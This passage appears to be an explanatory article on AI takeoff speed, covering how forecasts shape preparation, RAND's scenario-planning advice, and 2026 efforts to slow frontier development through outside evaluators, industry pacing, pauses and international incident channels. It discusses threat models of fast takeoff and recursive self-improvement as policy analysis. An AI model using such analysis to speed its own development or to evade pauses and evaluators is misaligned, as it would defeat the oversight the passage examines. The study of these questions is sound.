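Forecasts of takeoff can change how people prepare for it, and even how long it takes. The RAND researchers compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies began to plan around it because any that fell behind would lose to competitors, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The researchers think optimistic forecasts can attract money and talent to AI and so speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow investment or make people complacent.

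Unit labels could work the same way, but the direction of their effect is hard to predict. An official who hears "days-long" might install automatic shutdown systems now, since nothing else would be ready in time, or decide the situation is hopeless and work on something else. An official who hears "years-long" might use the years to plan or put off planning. Lewis and Oyserman's finding that people plan to start saving sooner when they think in days doesn't settle which reaction to expect, since nobody in those experiments had reason to think saving was hopeless.

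A state could easily make the mistake of delaying in a five-year takeoff. Suppose it notices the takeoff after 20 months, as on the exponential path, and needs another 24 to pass a law. If it starts at once, it finishes with 16 months to spare. If it waits two years first because it expects a "years-long" takeoff, it finishes eight months after the takeoff ends.

People can make the same mistake with timelines. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, complained that many newspaper articles dismissed the risks because AI was still so limited. These articles missed Bostrom's point that keeping very intelligent AI safe is a big enough problem to justify serious research even if such AI is decades away. Brundage also noted how hard it is to steer a technology while people are still developing it, and anyone who waits for takeoff to begin would have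 to do that.

The prospect of time to prepare can even become an argument for building AI sooner. Bostrom describes how someone might reason that people will prepare seriously only after a large research effort has begun, and that an effort begun earlier would have less technology to build on, take longer, and so give people more years to prepare. He uses this argument to show how a sound warning about a great danger can end up supporting the opposite of what the person who gave it wanted.

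Cotton-Barratt and Ord worry that safety researchers could make a fast takeoff more likely by talking so much about recursive self-improvement. The researchers discuss it because it could make takeoff fast, but AI developers may conclude from this that it is a powerful way to build AI.

The RAND researchers suggest treating forecasts like the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Similarly, a government could check what it would be able to do in a takeoff lasting months and in one lasting years, without first deciding which to expect. In the months-long case, any measure slower than a company's pause would have to be in place beforehand. Some forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, which could leave too little time for much of the preparation that the RAND report recommends. The researchers call this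 a reason for urgency rather than an argument against preparing.

### Calls to slow development in 2026

People can also try to make takeoff last longer instead of responding faster. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The evaluators would mainly shorten the delay in noticing a takeoff, because outsiders would see it before its products reached the public, while the coordination is meant to add time.

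So far, the part about noticing has found more support. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Three days later, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

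Axios reported on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could save days or weeks if one country detects something the other needs to know. But four days later the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

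The pauses of 2026 are short compared with the gaps in the examples above. If a company paused for two weeks during a six-month takeoff, the takeoff would last about 8% longer, or less if its competitors carried on. To leave time for the state's audit law, even with immediate notice, the takeoff would have to be slowed to last 24 months. One company can't do that alone, and companies have reasons not to try. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

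The timing of a slowdown also matters. If people stop for a year before takeoff starts, they delay it by a year and can use that time to prepare, but takeoff itself may be just as short. It may even be shorter if chip factories keep running, as in Kokotajlo's argument about a late AGI. A one-year pause halfway through a six-month takeoff would stretch it to 18 months, but people would have only three months to notice the takeoff, agree on what to do and stop every leading developer.
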